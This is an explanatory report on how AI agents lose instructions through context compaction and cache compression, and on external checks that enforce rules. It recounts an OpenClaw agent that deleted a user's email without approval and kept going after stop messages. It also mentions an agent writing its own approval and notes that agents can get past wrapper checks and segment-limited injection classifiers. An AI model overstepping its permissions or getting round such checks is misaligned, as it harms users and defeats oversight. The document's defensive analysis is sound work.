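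That timing is weak evidence, because these models' summaries omitted most rules anyway. The researchers therefore compared how often agents broke a rule after summaries that kept it and after summaries that dropped it. They excluded runs where cheating had started before the first compaction. Agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). Chance could easily produce a difference this size (p = 0.33).

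The ProgramBench results therefore don't settle whether lost rules cause cheating. They also don't contradict Chen's causal test, because Chen's user asked for the forbidden act, whereas a programming agent can go for hours without needing the internet. Violations in ProgramBench were so rare that even a doubling would be hard to detect.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summariser explicitly to preserve every lasting rule. In ConPact's chat histories, this instruction raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B, but most rules still disappeared. Storing the rules separately, where the summariser can't remove them, is more reliable.

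#### Pinning

Chen's method, constraint pinning, keeps the exact text of a rule in a protected store and adds it to the model's input after every compaction. The harness also checks that the new input still contains the rule. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main experiment. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

A pinned rule could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the spending limit. With pinning, agents completed 99% of these, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the store did not cause violations.

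Pinning requires a rule that someone can quote. If the office manager rejects two leather chairs without giving a reason, a careful assistant would stop suggesting leather, but the conversation contains no sentence to pin. Pinning an instruction such as "handle this supplier the way we did last year" may not be enough either, because its meaning depends on text that compaction may remove.

#### A register of rules

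*Lost in Context Compaction* tested a way to find the rules automatically. After each user message, a small language model checks whether the message contains an instruction that should apply to the rest of the session. If so, it adds a one-sentence version of the instruction to a register, which the harness attaches to the summary at each compaction.

The register retained 90.3% of rules in the chat histories, 93.7% in the tool-use histories and 95.1% in the research histories. When the model received the register, it chose the compliant response 93 to 96% of the time. Processing a 100,000-token history took at most about 13 seconds.

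Retaining over 90% of rules is a great improvement on most summaries, but it is not enough when losing a rule could be serious. If each rule had a 93% chance of entering the register, independently of the others, the register would capture all the rules in a ten-rule session only 48% of the time. Retention was lowest, at 88%, for rules about what the agent may do, such as the manager's ban on ordering. The register also draws only on the user's messages, so it would miss a rule the agent found in a policy file.

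Both methods also need a way to remove rules that no longer apply. If the manager writes "Go ahead and order them" and the next summary omits this approval, the agent would still see "Do not place an order until I have approved it" and ask again. This is a much safer mistake than an unauthorised order, but after several such questions the manager might well switch the protection off. Adding new rules and skipping duplicates, as the register does, would not by itself remove the old rule.

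Keeping a rule also does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. Chen recorded no violations with pinning, but the inbox agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the rule was repeated. Chen's agents each made one final decision, whereas the inbox agent had many opportunities to delete something, and its deletion tool had no built-in approval check. Hostile content in the material an agent reads can cause more rules to be lost, and Chen found that some attempts to override rules succeeded despite pinning.

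### Deleting cached tokens to save memory

A model can also lose access to part of its input while the text stays the same. It stores each token's key and value vectors in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with the input and can take up a lot of memory. Compression methods save memory by deleting some entries.

After cache compression deletes the entries for some tokens, later tokens can no longer attend to them and can use only the information that other tokens took from them earlier. The full rule would still appear in a log of the model's input, so an investigator who checked only the log might conclude that the model had the whole rule and gave it too little weight. The investigator also needs to know which entries the compression deleted.

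In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five compression methods on two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. As they deleted more of the cache, some instructions stopped working much earlier than others. They then studied system prompts that combined ordinary instructions with an order not to disclose them. With moderate compression, the models often still followed the ordinary instructions but revealed them when a user asked. With very heavy compression, the models revealed less because too little of the text remained to repeat.

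This happened partly because the methods deleted the two parts unevenly. StreamingLLM, for example, keeps a few tokens from the start and the most recent ones. Suppose a 60-token ban on disclosure precedes 240 tokens of other instructions, and the cache has room for 100 tokens. If the method keeps the first four and the last 96, 7% of the ban survives, compared with 40% of the other instructions. When the researchers put the ban last, the ordinary instructions deteriorated faster instead.

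They tested two remedies. One protects chosen tokens from deletion, much as pinning protects a rule from compaction. The other deletes the same share of each instruction:

b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

Here n is the number of tokens in instruction X or Y, and b is the number that the method keeps. In the example, it would keep 20 tokens of the ban and 80 of the rest, a third of each. On a score that gives equal weight to following the instructions and not revealing them, both remedies raised StreamingLLM's result by about 0.17 to 0.22, but the gains for some other methods were close to zero. Both remedies require someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends, and the experiments compressed only fixed prompts, not growing conversations.

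Trained refusals again proved more durable than written rules. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, each after about 2,000 tokens of filler text, and deleted roughly 70% of the cache. The refusal rate appeared to fall from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by a check for standard refusal phrases, but a trained classifier found almost no change, from 99.0% to 99.5%.

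Human reviewers examined 56 answers on which the two checks disagreed and sided with the classifier on 53. The model had mostly still refused, but in different words, so an operator who relied on the phrase check would have recorded a safety failure that mostly had not happened. The phrase check showed a similar drop when the prompt contained no system message, so the loss of written safety text can't explain the drop. However, on a second set of 200 harmful requests, the classifier also found that compression reduced refusals, from 97.0% to 92.5%.

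## Reports from systems in use

The experiment in which an agent deleted emails after compaction copied a real incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had to stop an OpenClaw agent that was clearing out her inbox without permission. Her description of the incident spread widely, but the public evidence covers only part of what happened.

### The deleted inbox

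Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions by phone. It had worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox. According to *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware), the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she told it to check another inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

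The agent started deleting mail without asking. Willison (2026), whose blog reproduces Yue's posts, describes a screenshot in which the agent runs one command after another. A comment in one of them introduces a "nuclear option", which is to trash everything older than 15 February that isn't on the agent's keep list. Another comment reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes.

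It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent later told her that it had trashed and archived hundreds. That count is the agent's own and includes emails that were only archived. The incident databases differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a summary that an AI model wrote from press reports, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

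### Evidence for the lost instruction

Yue thinks her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that compaction lost her instruction. This is plausible and would explain the weeks of success. A small inbox may never fill the context window, so the trial showed only that the agent obeyed a rule in its context, not that the rule would survive compaction.

The screenshots don't confirm the diagnosis. They show the agent's commands and Yue's attempts to stop it, but not the summary or the input the model received before its first deletion. According to CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, nobody has published session logs, a full transcript of the prompts or a technical post-mortem from OpenClaw's developers. OpenClaw saves transcripts as files users can open, so the evidence may still exist on Yue's computer.

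Something besides the missing rule may have contributed, because losing an instruction to wait doesn't give an agent a reason to delete anything. The agent already had permission to archive mail in some accounts and could have carried that permission over to the next one. Instructions to "be proactive" in its configuration files could also have prompted it to act. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explains that she had deleted all the instructions of this kind she could find before the incident, but might have missed some and hadn't worked that part out yet.

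The agent's apology is weak evidence for or against Yue's diagnosis. When she asked whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That seems to contradict her diagnosis, but her question had just restated the rule, so an agent that had lost the rule could easily have given the same answer.

The agent then wrote the rule into its memory file. Tom's Hardware describes this file as a safeguard whose contents effectively survive compaction. That depends on whether the harness reloads the file afterwards. In Chen's experiments, compaction raised violations almost as much for policies stored as memory entries as for policies in a user's message.

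### The stop messages

Compaction can't explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue told it to stop. She sent her stop messages after the deletions had begun, so a summary of older text could not have left them out.

The likely cause is a list of stop phrases in OpenClaw's code. When a message matches a phrase on the list, the software aborts the run itself instead of relying on the model to obey. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the old list had only six entries: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The software ignored capitalization, but the whole message had to match an entry. The table compares Yue's messages with the old list and with the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

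| Time | Yue's message | On the old list? | On the current list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

Several people pointed out to Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked. Most users would not guess that adding a word to an emergency command disables it.

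OpenClaw published the longer list on 25 February, two days after Yue's post. The change was almost certainly a response to her case, because the new entries include three of her messages word for word and the OpenClaw (2026) release notes give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example. However, the record of the change doesn't mention her, and nobody has said which version she was running.

If a message doesn't match the list, OpenClaw treats it as ordinary text for the model, which may not receive it immediately. By default, OpenClaw currently lets running tools finish, then passes the message to the model before its next decision. If the running tool is a script that loops through an entire inbox deleting emails, the message arrives after the deletions. The documentation of openskynet, a modified copy of OpenClaw, describes a default that holds new messages until the whole run ends. With that setting,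 the model could have kept deleting without ever receiving Yue's orders.

Yue's settings are unknown, so it is also possible that the model received her messages and carried on anyway. The OECD entry states that the agent ignored her commands, but the screenshots don't show whether it received them.

### Rules in real coding sessions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* studied how often compaction loses rules in ordinary use, which a single case can't show. It analysed SWE-chat, a collection of transcripts of real users working with coding agents.

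The researchers sampled 44 sessions with at least one compaction. A language model read each conversation up to the compaction and listed the rules that the user had explicitly stated and still applied, 269 in all. The researchers then gave the model only the summary and the list of rules, and asked whether an agent working from that summary would still have each rule. The summaries kept 81% of the rules.

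The losses were very uneven.

| Kind of rule | Example | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Limit on what the agent may touch | Leave a certain file alone | 36.8% |
| All rules, including other kinds | | 19% |

The office manager's rule, "Do not place an order until I have approved it", is closest to a process instruction, so the overall figure of 81% is too high for rules like it.

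GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, repeated the judging and marked 24.5% of the rules as missing, compared with 19% for the first model. It also ranked process instructions and limits in the opposite order, so the small difference between them in the table is not meaningful. Both models marked feature requirements as missing least often.

#### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

In the controlled study that included the inbox experiment, only 17% of the planted rules survived on average, 64 points lower than in SWE-chat. The mix of rules accounts for roughly a quarter of that gap. More than a third of the SWE-chat rules were feature requirements, which a summary needs in order to describe the task at all. Among SWE-chat's process instructions and limits alone, about 64% survived.

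Differences between the models probably account for much of the rest. The controlled study tested mostly open models with context windows of around 128,000 tokens, whereas the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code. Within the controlled study, rates also varied widely with the summariser and the prompt.

The results also depend on how the rules were sampled. The experimenters planted each rule in the first message of a very long history, where summaries are most likely to lose it. SWE-chat users could state a rule at any point, including just before the compaction. The SWE-chat analysis also left out rules that no longer applied to the task and counted a rule as kept if the summary clearly implied it.

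Realistic wording is not the explanation, because the methods in the controlled study also lost most of the rules that people had written themselves.

The SWE-chat figures follow each rule through one compaction, but long sessions have many. If 64% of process instructions and limits survived each compaction, independently of the last, 26% would remain after three. The true decline may be slower, because a rule prominent enough to survive one compaction is more likely to survive the next.

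#### Did users' lost rules get broken?

After compaction, agents broke 7 of the 24 lost rules that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). A difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

The comparison also mixes different kinds of failure. Of the 26 broken rules that the summary had kept, 18 were feature requirements or exact technical values, where a violation may just mean that the agent wrote faulty code. Process instructions and limits are closer to safety instructions, and agents broke 4 of the 13 that the summary had lost and 4 of the 38 it had kept. This gap is wider than the overall one, but it is based on only eight violations, seven of them of process instructions.

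There is good evidence from real sessions about how often summaries lose rules, but still little about what happens afterward. Like the ProgramBench results, this evidence doesn't contradict Chen's controlled test.

### Trained safeguards in long conversations

Companies have also reported failures in safety behaviour that was trained into the model rather than written in a prompt. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in a post called *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

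The statement concerned trained behaviour, so it shows that a long conversation can weaken a safeguard that does not depend on a written rule. It is not evidence that software had cut or summarised away such a rule. The finding that trained norms survive compaction better than organisational rules therefore does not show that those norms will hold through hundreds of messages from a distressed user.

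OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would route some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. The next month it reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long conversations. This is encouraging, but a figure for long conversations alone can't show that length no longer affects reliability. Testing that requires making the same request early and late in a conversation and comparing the answers.

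### Text that disappears from products

Users have reported other losses of text, though rarely of safety text. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a thriller game played with Claude in a single chat of more than six thousand messages. The app had compacted the chat at least six times. After a compaction on 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 could not recount what had happened a few scenes earlier, and it guessed one event wrongly.

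After earlier compactions in the same chat, the model had received a note that a file held the full conversation. This time the model tried two ways of finding the older text, and both failed. EshAlora attributes one failure to the loss of the stored transcript and the other to a safety filter flag that blocked access. The app gave no warning. A saved copy of the history is therefore a poor backup for a rule unless someone has checked that the model can read it.

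The Daily Star mentions similar complaints on GitHub from OpenClaw users who lost days of an agent's context to silent compaction. The test of the "auto" setting described earlier, from OpenAI's developer forum, suggests that a live service cut tens of thousands of tokens from a message that should have fitted, but the message was only test material.

None of these reports shows truncation removing a system prompt or safety rule from a product that customers were using. However, the documented overflow rules make such a loss possible, and in some software predictable.

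Users are also least likely to notice this kind of loss. EshAlora knew the plot and could see the model had got it wrong, but a customer usually can't see the operator's system prompt, so they can't tell that a sentence is missing from it.

### Counting silent failures

A case report can establish that a failure happens, but not how often. Yue's screenshots show that an agent can keep clearing an inbox while its user is telling it to stop. Because nobody knows how many people ran similar jobs without trouble, the failure rate could be one in a hundred such jobs or one in a million.

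Counting more reports would not help much. Krebs on Security (2026) and many other outlets covered Yue's case, but they relied on the same few posts, so twenty articles would still describe one incident. The case also got attention because of who she is. Fortune (2026) describes her as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day, and a less prominent user would not have had that coverage. Despite this attention, the AI Incident Database created its entry only in June, almost four months later, and lists a single report.

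Reports can also put unrelated failures together. The Daily Star follows Yue's story with that of Chris Boyd, a software engineer whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages after he gave it access to iMessage. The newspaper doesn't give a cause, and the agent may have lost an instruction or never had one, so the case can't count as evidence about compaction.

Unreported failures are the larger problem. In the SWE-chat analysis, researchers could trace what happened after 48 rules were lost. Half of the rules never became relevant again, and agents followed or happened to comply with another 17. Agents broke the remaining 7, so even a user who noticed every violation would have missed about 85% of the losses.

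A user who notices a violation will report it publicly only if they remember giving the rule, suspect the software rather than their own wording, and take the trouble to write about it. Many will repeat the instruction and carry on. If one in ten violations led to a public report, which is probably an overestimate, the 48 losses would have produced less than one report.

The SWE-chat method avoids this problem by comparing the rules before a compaction with the summary after it, so it counts a loss even if nobody noticed it. Companies that run agents could apply the same method to far more than 44 sessions from their own logs and publish how often each kind of rule is lost.

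## Safety checks placed outside the prompt

With better counts, a company would know how often its agents lose each kind of rule. It can also avoid relying on the prompt for the rules that matter most. If a rule must always hold, software should enforce it without depending on how well a model reads a long text.

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li (2026) argues that training can't build safe action into a model's weights, so the limits have to be outside the model, at the point where it acts. Li wants these limits to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds complete mediation, another old computer security principle, which requires software to check every access and therefore every tool call an agent makes. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026),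 either the model itself or improvised code in the application currently decides whether to run a tool.

### One rule as a sentence and as a check

Take the rule "Never delete email without my approval." As a sentence, it stands in the user's first message. As a permission check, it is a few lines of code in the tool that deletes email:

1. The agent calls the tool with a list of messages to delete.
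2. The tool looks for each message in a record of approvals. Only a button on the user's screen can add to this record.
3. If all the messages are in the record, the tool deletes them. Otherwise it deletes nothing and returns an error: "Deletion needs the user's approval. Show the user the list and wait."

Suppose the inbox holds 460 emails and compaction drops the sentence. If the sentence was the only safeguard, the agent may decide that 300 promotional emails are clutter and delete them. With the check, the agent makes the same decision and calls the same tool, but it gets an error and the emails stay where they are. The error message also reminds the agent of the missing instruction when it is needed.

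The approval record must be stored where the agent has no write access. One agent in the inbox experiment wrote its own approval, which would have had no effect on this tool. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that contextual information can inform a decision without granting authority.

An approval should also be specific. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends tying each one to an object, a purpose and a duration. A user's approval to delete twelve newsletters today, for example, shouldn't cover the other 448 emails or next week's newsletters.

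### Closing the other routes

A check can block only the actions that pass through it. Summer Yue's agent ran commands on her computer, so a check inside a mail plugin would not have stopped a script that contacted the mail server directly. It is safer to put the check on the server or to restrict the agent's login, which could allow the agent to read and label mail but not delete it. The restriction also has to cover other actions that result in deletion, such as moving a message to the trash, if the mail program empties it after 30 days, or creating a filter that discards new mail as it arrives.

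Excess permissions are easy to overlook because they produce no error. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* warns that controls designed for people quietly grant too much access when companies apply them to agents. Cloudflare sells access controls, but it sensibly advises reducing the agent's capabilities so that there is less to judge.

*The Compliance Gap* tested a simple safeguard outside the prompt. When the experimenters removed the tools that let models process files in bulk, compliance with the instruction to open each file separately rose from 0% to 75%. The models are now old, but the increase is striking because the wording of the instruction did not change.

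The remaining 25% may reflect a limit of all such measures. Removing a shortcut doesn't make a model open every file, and a permission check can block an action but can't make an agent perform one. A developer can often get around this by making the required step a condition for a later action. For example, the tool that submits an audit report could reject the report until the log shows that the agent opened all fifty files. The condition has to use the log rather than the agent's own account. In the same study, nine people who read only the models' answers failed to recognise any of 15 sessions in which the model had complied.

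### Approvals that people will read

A user who has to approve 460 deletions one by one will soon click without looking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a comparison of five commercial agents, which found that the agents often make users choose between burdensome manual approvals and automatic decisions by a language model. Automatic decisions bring back some of the original problem, because they again depend on a model's reading of a text.

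*Proactive Service Agents* offers a way to ask less often, by separating actions into five tiers. An inbox agent could use them like this:

| Tier | Example | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open a message | Allow |
| Drafting | Write a reply without sending it | Allow |
| Reversible change | Archive a message | Allow, and keep a log for undoing it |
| External communication | Send a reply | Ask, showing the text and recipients |
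| Irreversible action | Delete permanently | Ask, showing the full list |

Software also needs a rule for when no user is available to approve an action. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found designs ranging from almost no safety controls to several layers. In Claude Code, some helper agents run in the background and can't ask the user questions, so the harness denies their requests for approval. This is the right default for deletion because a wrong approval may delete the user's mail, which is worse than the time lost to a wrong denial.

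### Turning an instruction file into checks

Programmers can't write a check by hand for every rule a user thinks of. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, automates the work for coding agents that read their standing instructions from a file. The system has four steps:

1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" therefore applies only to tests of the backend.
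2. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense alone.
3. Language models turn most of the rules into short programs, which developers can read, edit or switch off.
4. While the agent works, these programs check its commands and its code, and report any rule it has broken.

The instruction file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, for example, forbids the command "npm run compile". When an agent enters it, a wrapper blocks the command and returns an error with the rule and the correct procedure.

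Sharma tested the system with GPT-5.2 on 300 programming tasks from 12 projects.

| Setup | Final code passed all checks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file in the prompt only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instruction file plus review by a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Instruction file plus ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The first column makes ContextCov look better than it is, because its agent had up to five rounds to correct its code against the same checks that then produced the score. The checks were also imperfect, since human reviewers confirmed only 82.8% of a sample of 384 reported violations. The second model reviewed the finished code and found no problems in 30.1% of ContextCov's results and 29.2% of those from the prompt alone. Sharma explains that the reviewer objected to different things from the checks. That is plausible, but it leaves the gain without independent confirmation.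 The result for forbidden commands is more reliable because it follows from the design, since a command that the wrapper stops doesn't run.

The instruction file stayed in the agent's prompt throughout, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the file is lost. But the checks don't read the conversation, so they would still run after it was compacted.

Strict checks can also block legitimate work. ContextCov applies the strictest interpretation of an ambiguous rule, so "Use pnpm" blocks three rival tools everywhere, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma defends this choice because developers can correct a false alarm but may never notice a missed violation. The agent still solved slightly more tasks with the checks than without them, although the average task took 29% longer.

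ContextCov is meant for well-intentioned agents that make mistakes. Its wrapper intercepts a command only when the agent calls the program by its short name, so an agent could bypass the wrapper by typing the program's full path. The operating system must enforce any rule that has to hold even in that case.

### A robot that must not touch the bottle

*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared a written prohibition with an external check in a setting where violations are easy to measure. Language models wrote programs to control a robot arm, which had to move an object, such as a carton of orange juice, without touching an obstacle, such as a wine bottle. Although the prompt included this prohibition and the models' reasoning mentioned the obstacle, the arm usually hit it.

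SafeHarness adds two procedures. For the route, a separate vision model draws boxes around the objects, and the language model proposes a path. Ordinary code then rejects any path that passes within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it, and the language model has to propose another. For picking up and putting down objects, the software tests whether the obstacle is right next to the target. If it is, the arm has to approach from the far side.

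The researchers ran 32 simulated tasks ten times each and counted a collision if the obstacle moved more than a millimetre. The table shows the percentage of runs.

| Model and setup | Task completed | Obstacle untouched | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prohibition in the prompt | 56.2 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.5, SafeHarness | 78.8 | 86.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prohibition in the prompt | 50.0 | 34.4 | 18.8 |
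| GPT-6 Astra, SafeHarness | 81.2 | 91.9 | 78.1 |

The stronger model was no safer with the prohibition alone. Part of the problem was a library of ready-made movements, which the models reused even when an obstacle stood in the way. Without this library, GPT-6 Astra left the obstacle untouched in 62.5% of runs, but it completed only 34.4% of the tasks. On a real robot arm, SafeHarness raised GPT-5.5's rate of avoiding obstacles from 45.0% to 82.5%, with 20 trials of each of two tasks.

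Xu and colleagues also argue that a prohibition near the start of a conversation loses influence as the conversation grows, whereas their software stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't vary the length of the conversation. The models could still restate the prohibition as they broke it, so the experiment shows the value of a check when a rule is present and ignored. It is weaker evidence that a check helps when a rule loses influence over a long conversation or is no longer in it.

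Checking accounts for only part of the improvement. SafeHarness also gives the model a way to plan a route around an obstacle, which it lacked before, and this probably explains much of the rise in completed tasks. A fairer test of the check would keep the route planner and switch off only the rejection of bad paths.

Even with the check, GPT-6 Astra moved the obstacle in 8.1% of runs. The software measures the scene only approximately, which limits how accurately it can enforce a distance.

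The form of a safety check affects how many tasks a robot completes. AEGIS, an earlier safety layer, adjusts each movement command from an existing robot controller but can't suggest a different route. It raised the share of runs with the obstacle untouched from 17.1% to 68.9%, but completion of the longer tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. SafeHarness returns a rejected path to the model for another attempt, and it completed 77.5% of those longer tasks with GPT-6 Astra. An error from the email tool should likewise include what the agent may do next.

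### Rules that need judgement

A distance of 12 centimetres or a $100 spending limit is easy to code, but an instruction like "Don't order anything that looks cheap" is not. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) points out that traditional software has precise boundaries of authority, whereas agents receive theirs in natural language, which is ambiguous and depends on context.

VS Code has a rule that one component must not use another's storage keys just to change the other component. Applying the rule requires knowing what the code is for, so ContextCov uses a language model to judge whether code breaks it. Because that judgement may be wrong, ContextCov only warns about a possible violation and doesn't block it.

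*MetaPermit* (2026) divides the decision between a model and fixed rules. The model answers five questions about a proposed action:

- Does the user's request call for an action?
- Is the goal clear?
- Is the action risky?
- Is this tool necessary for the goal?
- Do the details, such as the recipient or the account, match the goal?

Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. If the office manager asks for a comparison of suppliers and the agent tries to press "Confirm purchase", the model's answers should be that the action is risky and that the purchase tool isn't necessary for a comparison. The rules can block the purchase whatever else the conversation contains.

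The model can still answer wrongly, but each question is narrow and requires only a short text containing the request and the proposed action. The harness has to take the request from the original conversation, because a summary might change "compare suppliers" to "buy chairs", which would make the purchase look necessary.

### Four places to check an image

An image generator doesn't choose among tools, so the children's book publisher needs different protection than the office manager does. A service can check the prompt, steer the image away from unwanted content during generation, remove a concept from the model's weights, or check the finished image.

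#### Checking the prompt

An input classifier is a program that labels a prompt as acceptable or not before generation starts. This keeps the service from making pictures it would have to discard, but the classifier checks only the words. For *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written and that were likely to lead to inappropriate pictures. A standard tool for detecting toxic language flagged only 1.5% of the prompts, yet 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the full set were inappropriate. Modern classifiers are much better, but a prompt for a crowded medieval market still doesn't show whether the guards in the picture will carry swords.

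#### Steering with a separate safety text

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method Schramowski and colleagues proposed, gives the generator a second text that lists unwanted content. At each step the image model makes a third noise prediction, using this safety text, and the software combines all three:

ε = ε_empty + s × (ε_prompt − ε_empty − γ)

γ = μ × (ε_safety − ε_empty)

The correction γ works separately on each value in the picture. Its strength μ is zero where the prompt's prediction exceeds the safety text's by at least a small threshold. Elsewhere μ grows with the difference between the two predictions, up to a maximum of 1. (The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the scaled difference, but the limit described in the text requires the smaller.)

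With the earlier numbers, the empty prompt predicts 0.20, the real prompt predicts 0.30, and s is 7.5, which gives 0.95 without a correction. If the safety text predicts 0.32 and μ is 1, then γ is 0.12 and the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.05. The correction cancels the prompt's effect at that point and slightly reverses it. If the safety text predicts only 0.25 and the threshold is 0.01, μ is zero and the result stays at 0.95. A negative prompt has no such threshold, so it changes the whole image.

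Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures from each of their prompts. Their method cut the share of inappropriate pictures from 39% to 19% at the medium setting, 13% at the strong setting and 9% at the maximum. Using the unwanted content as a negative prompt cut it to 18%, so the method did better only at its two strongest settings. The image classifiers used to count inappropriate pictures had a false alarm rate of about 9%, so few of the pictures still flagged at the maximum setting may have been inappropriate.

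CLIP still processes the safety text, but separately from the user's prompt, so a long prompt can't push it past the 77-token cutoff. The default text, which Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* shows how to inspect and edit, is also short enough to fit. Its 28 words and 19 commas make 47 tokens if every word is one token, and 75, the most that fit, if every word splits into two.

An operator who extends the list has at most about 28 tokens left. Position within the list could also matter. "Weapons" comes at about token 40, well past the point where CLIP starts to use text less, so the publisher might do better to move that word to the front. A single list may also be a poor design, because *When Safety Collides* (2026) found that different categories of harm consistently call for corrections in different directions.

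#### Removing a concept from the weights

Concept removal retrains the generator, or alters its attention, so that it no longer produces a concept such as nudity. *SafeRoPE* (2026) describes this as the approach behind most existing safety methods for image generators. The restriction doesn't depend on any text reaching the model, so neither truncation nor a late position can weaken it.

Removal can be incomplete, because a model that no longer responds to one word may still draw the same thing from a description. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) cites a work on such models whose title includes the words "Are Still Easy To Generate Unsafe Images". Removal can also damage neighbouring concepts. A model that has lost "sword" may draw kitchen knives badly, and a general image-quality score might not reflect this.

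Like a trained refusal, it suits universal rules better than local ones, because a history publisher may need the swords that the children's publisher doesn't want. Schramowski and colleagues also advise against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data, because the model must be able to recognise such content for their method to steer it away.

#### Checking the finished picture

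An output classifier examines the picture itself, so the length and order of the prompt don't affect it. Even if CLIP never received "no weapons", the classifier can still detect the sword. Of the four methods, this one protects best against the failures described so far, provided the classifier has a category for swords.

Stable Diffusion came with a classifier of this kind, which replaces a suspect picture with a black one. In an interview with CVPR Daily, Patrick Schramowski warned that it could unexpectedly block the picture for a prompt as ordinary as "Asian woman". Users who run the software themselves can also switch the classifier off, and Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that had apparently done so.

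| Method | Can a long prompt weaken it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Yes, if the prompt exceeds its own limit | Harmless words can lead to unsafe pictures |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | No, but its own text has a limit | Depends on how CLIP encodes the list |
| Concept removal | No | Often incomplete, and the same for every customer |
| Output classifier | No | Acts only after the picture exists, and misses some cases |

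### Classifiers have length limits too

Token limits can also weaken a text classifier meant to protect a prompt. Meta's Prompt Guard, a small model that screens text for attempts to override an agent's instructions, reads at most 512 tokens at a time. If software cuts a longer email to its first 512 tokens, an attack at token 600 never reaches the classifier. The classifier then labels the email as safe, which is worse than having no label because the operator will trust it.

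Meta advises developers to split longer text into segments and run the classifier on each one. A 10,000-token document needs 20 segments. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless documents of that length. A segment boundary can also split an attack into two parts that each look harmless. Overlapping the segments reduces this risk but creates more segments and therefore more false alarms.

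Llama Guard, Meta's larger classifier for harmful content, has the same context window as the language model it is built on. The window was 4,096 tokens in the first version, 8,192 in the second and 128,000 in the third. With the largest window, developers rarely need to split text. But a classifier has no question to guide its search, so it may well miss one harmful sentence in 100,000 tokens. Checking short segments is therefore useful even when the whole text fits.

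A permission check avoids the problem because it reads the proposed action instead of the conversation. For example, a list of emails to delete is no harder to check after two hours of work than after two minutes.

### Combining layers

OpenAI's image generator combines several checks, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how well they work on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. For each picture that broke the rules, testers recorded whether the check on the prompt or the check on the image would have caught it. Thinking mode, in the last column, lets the model reason before it draws.

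| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
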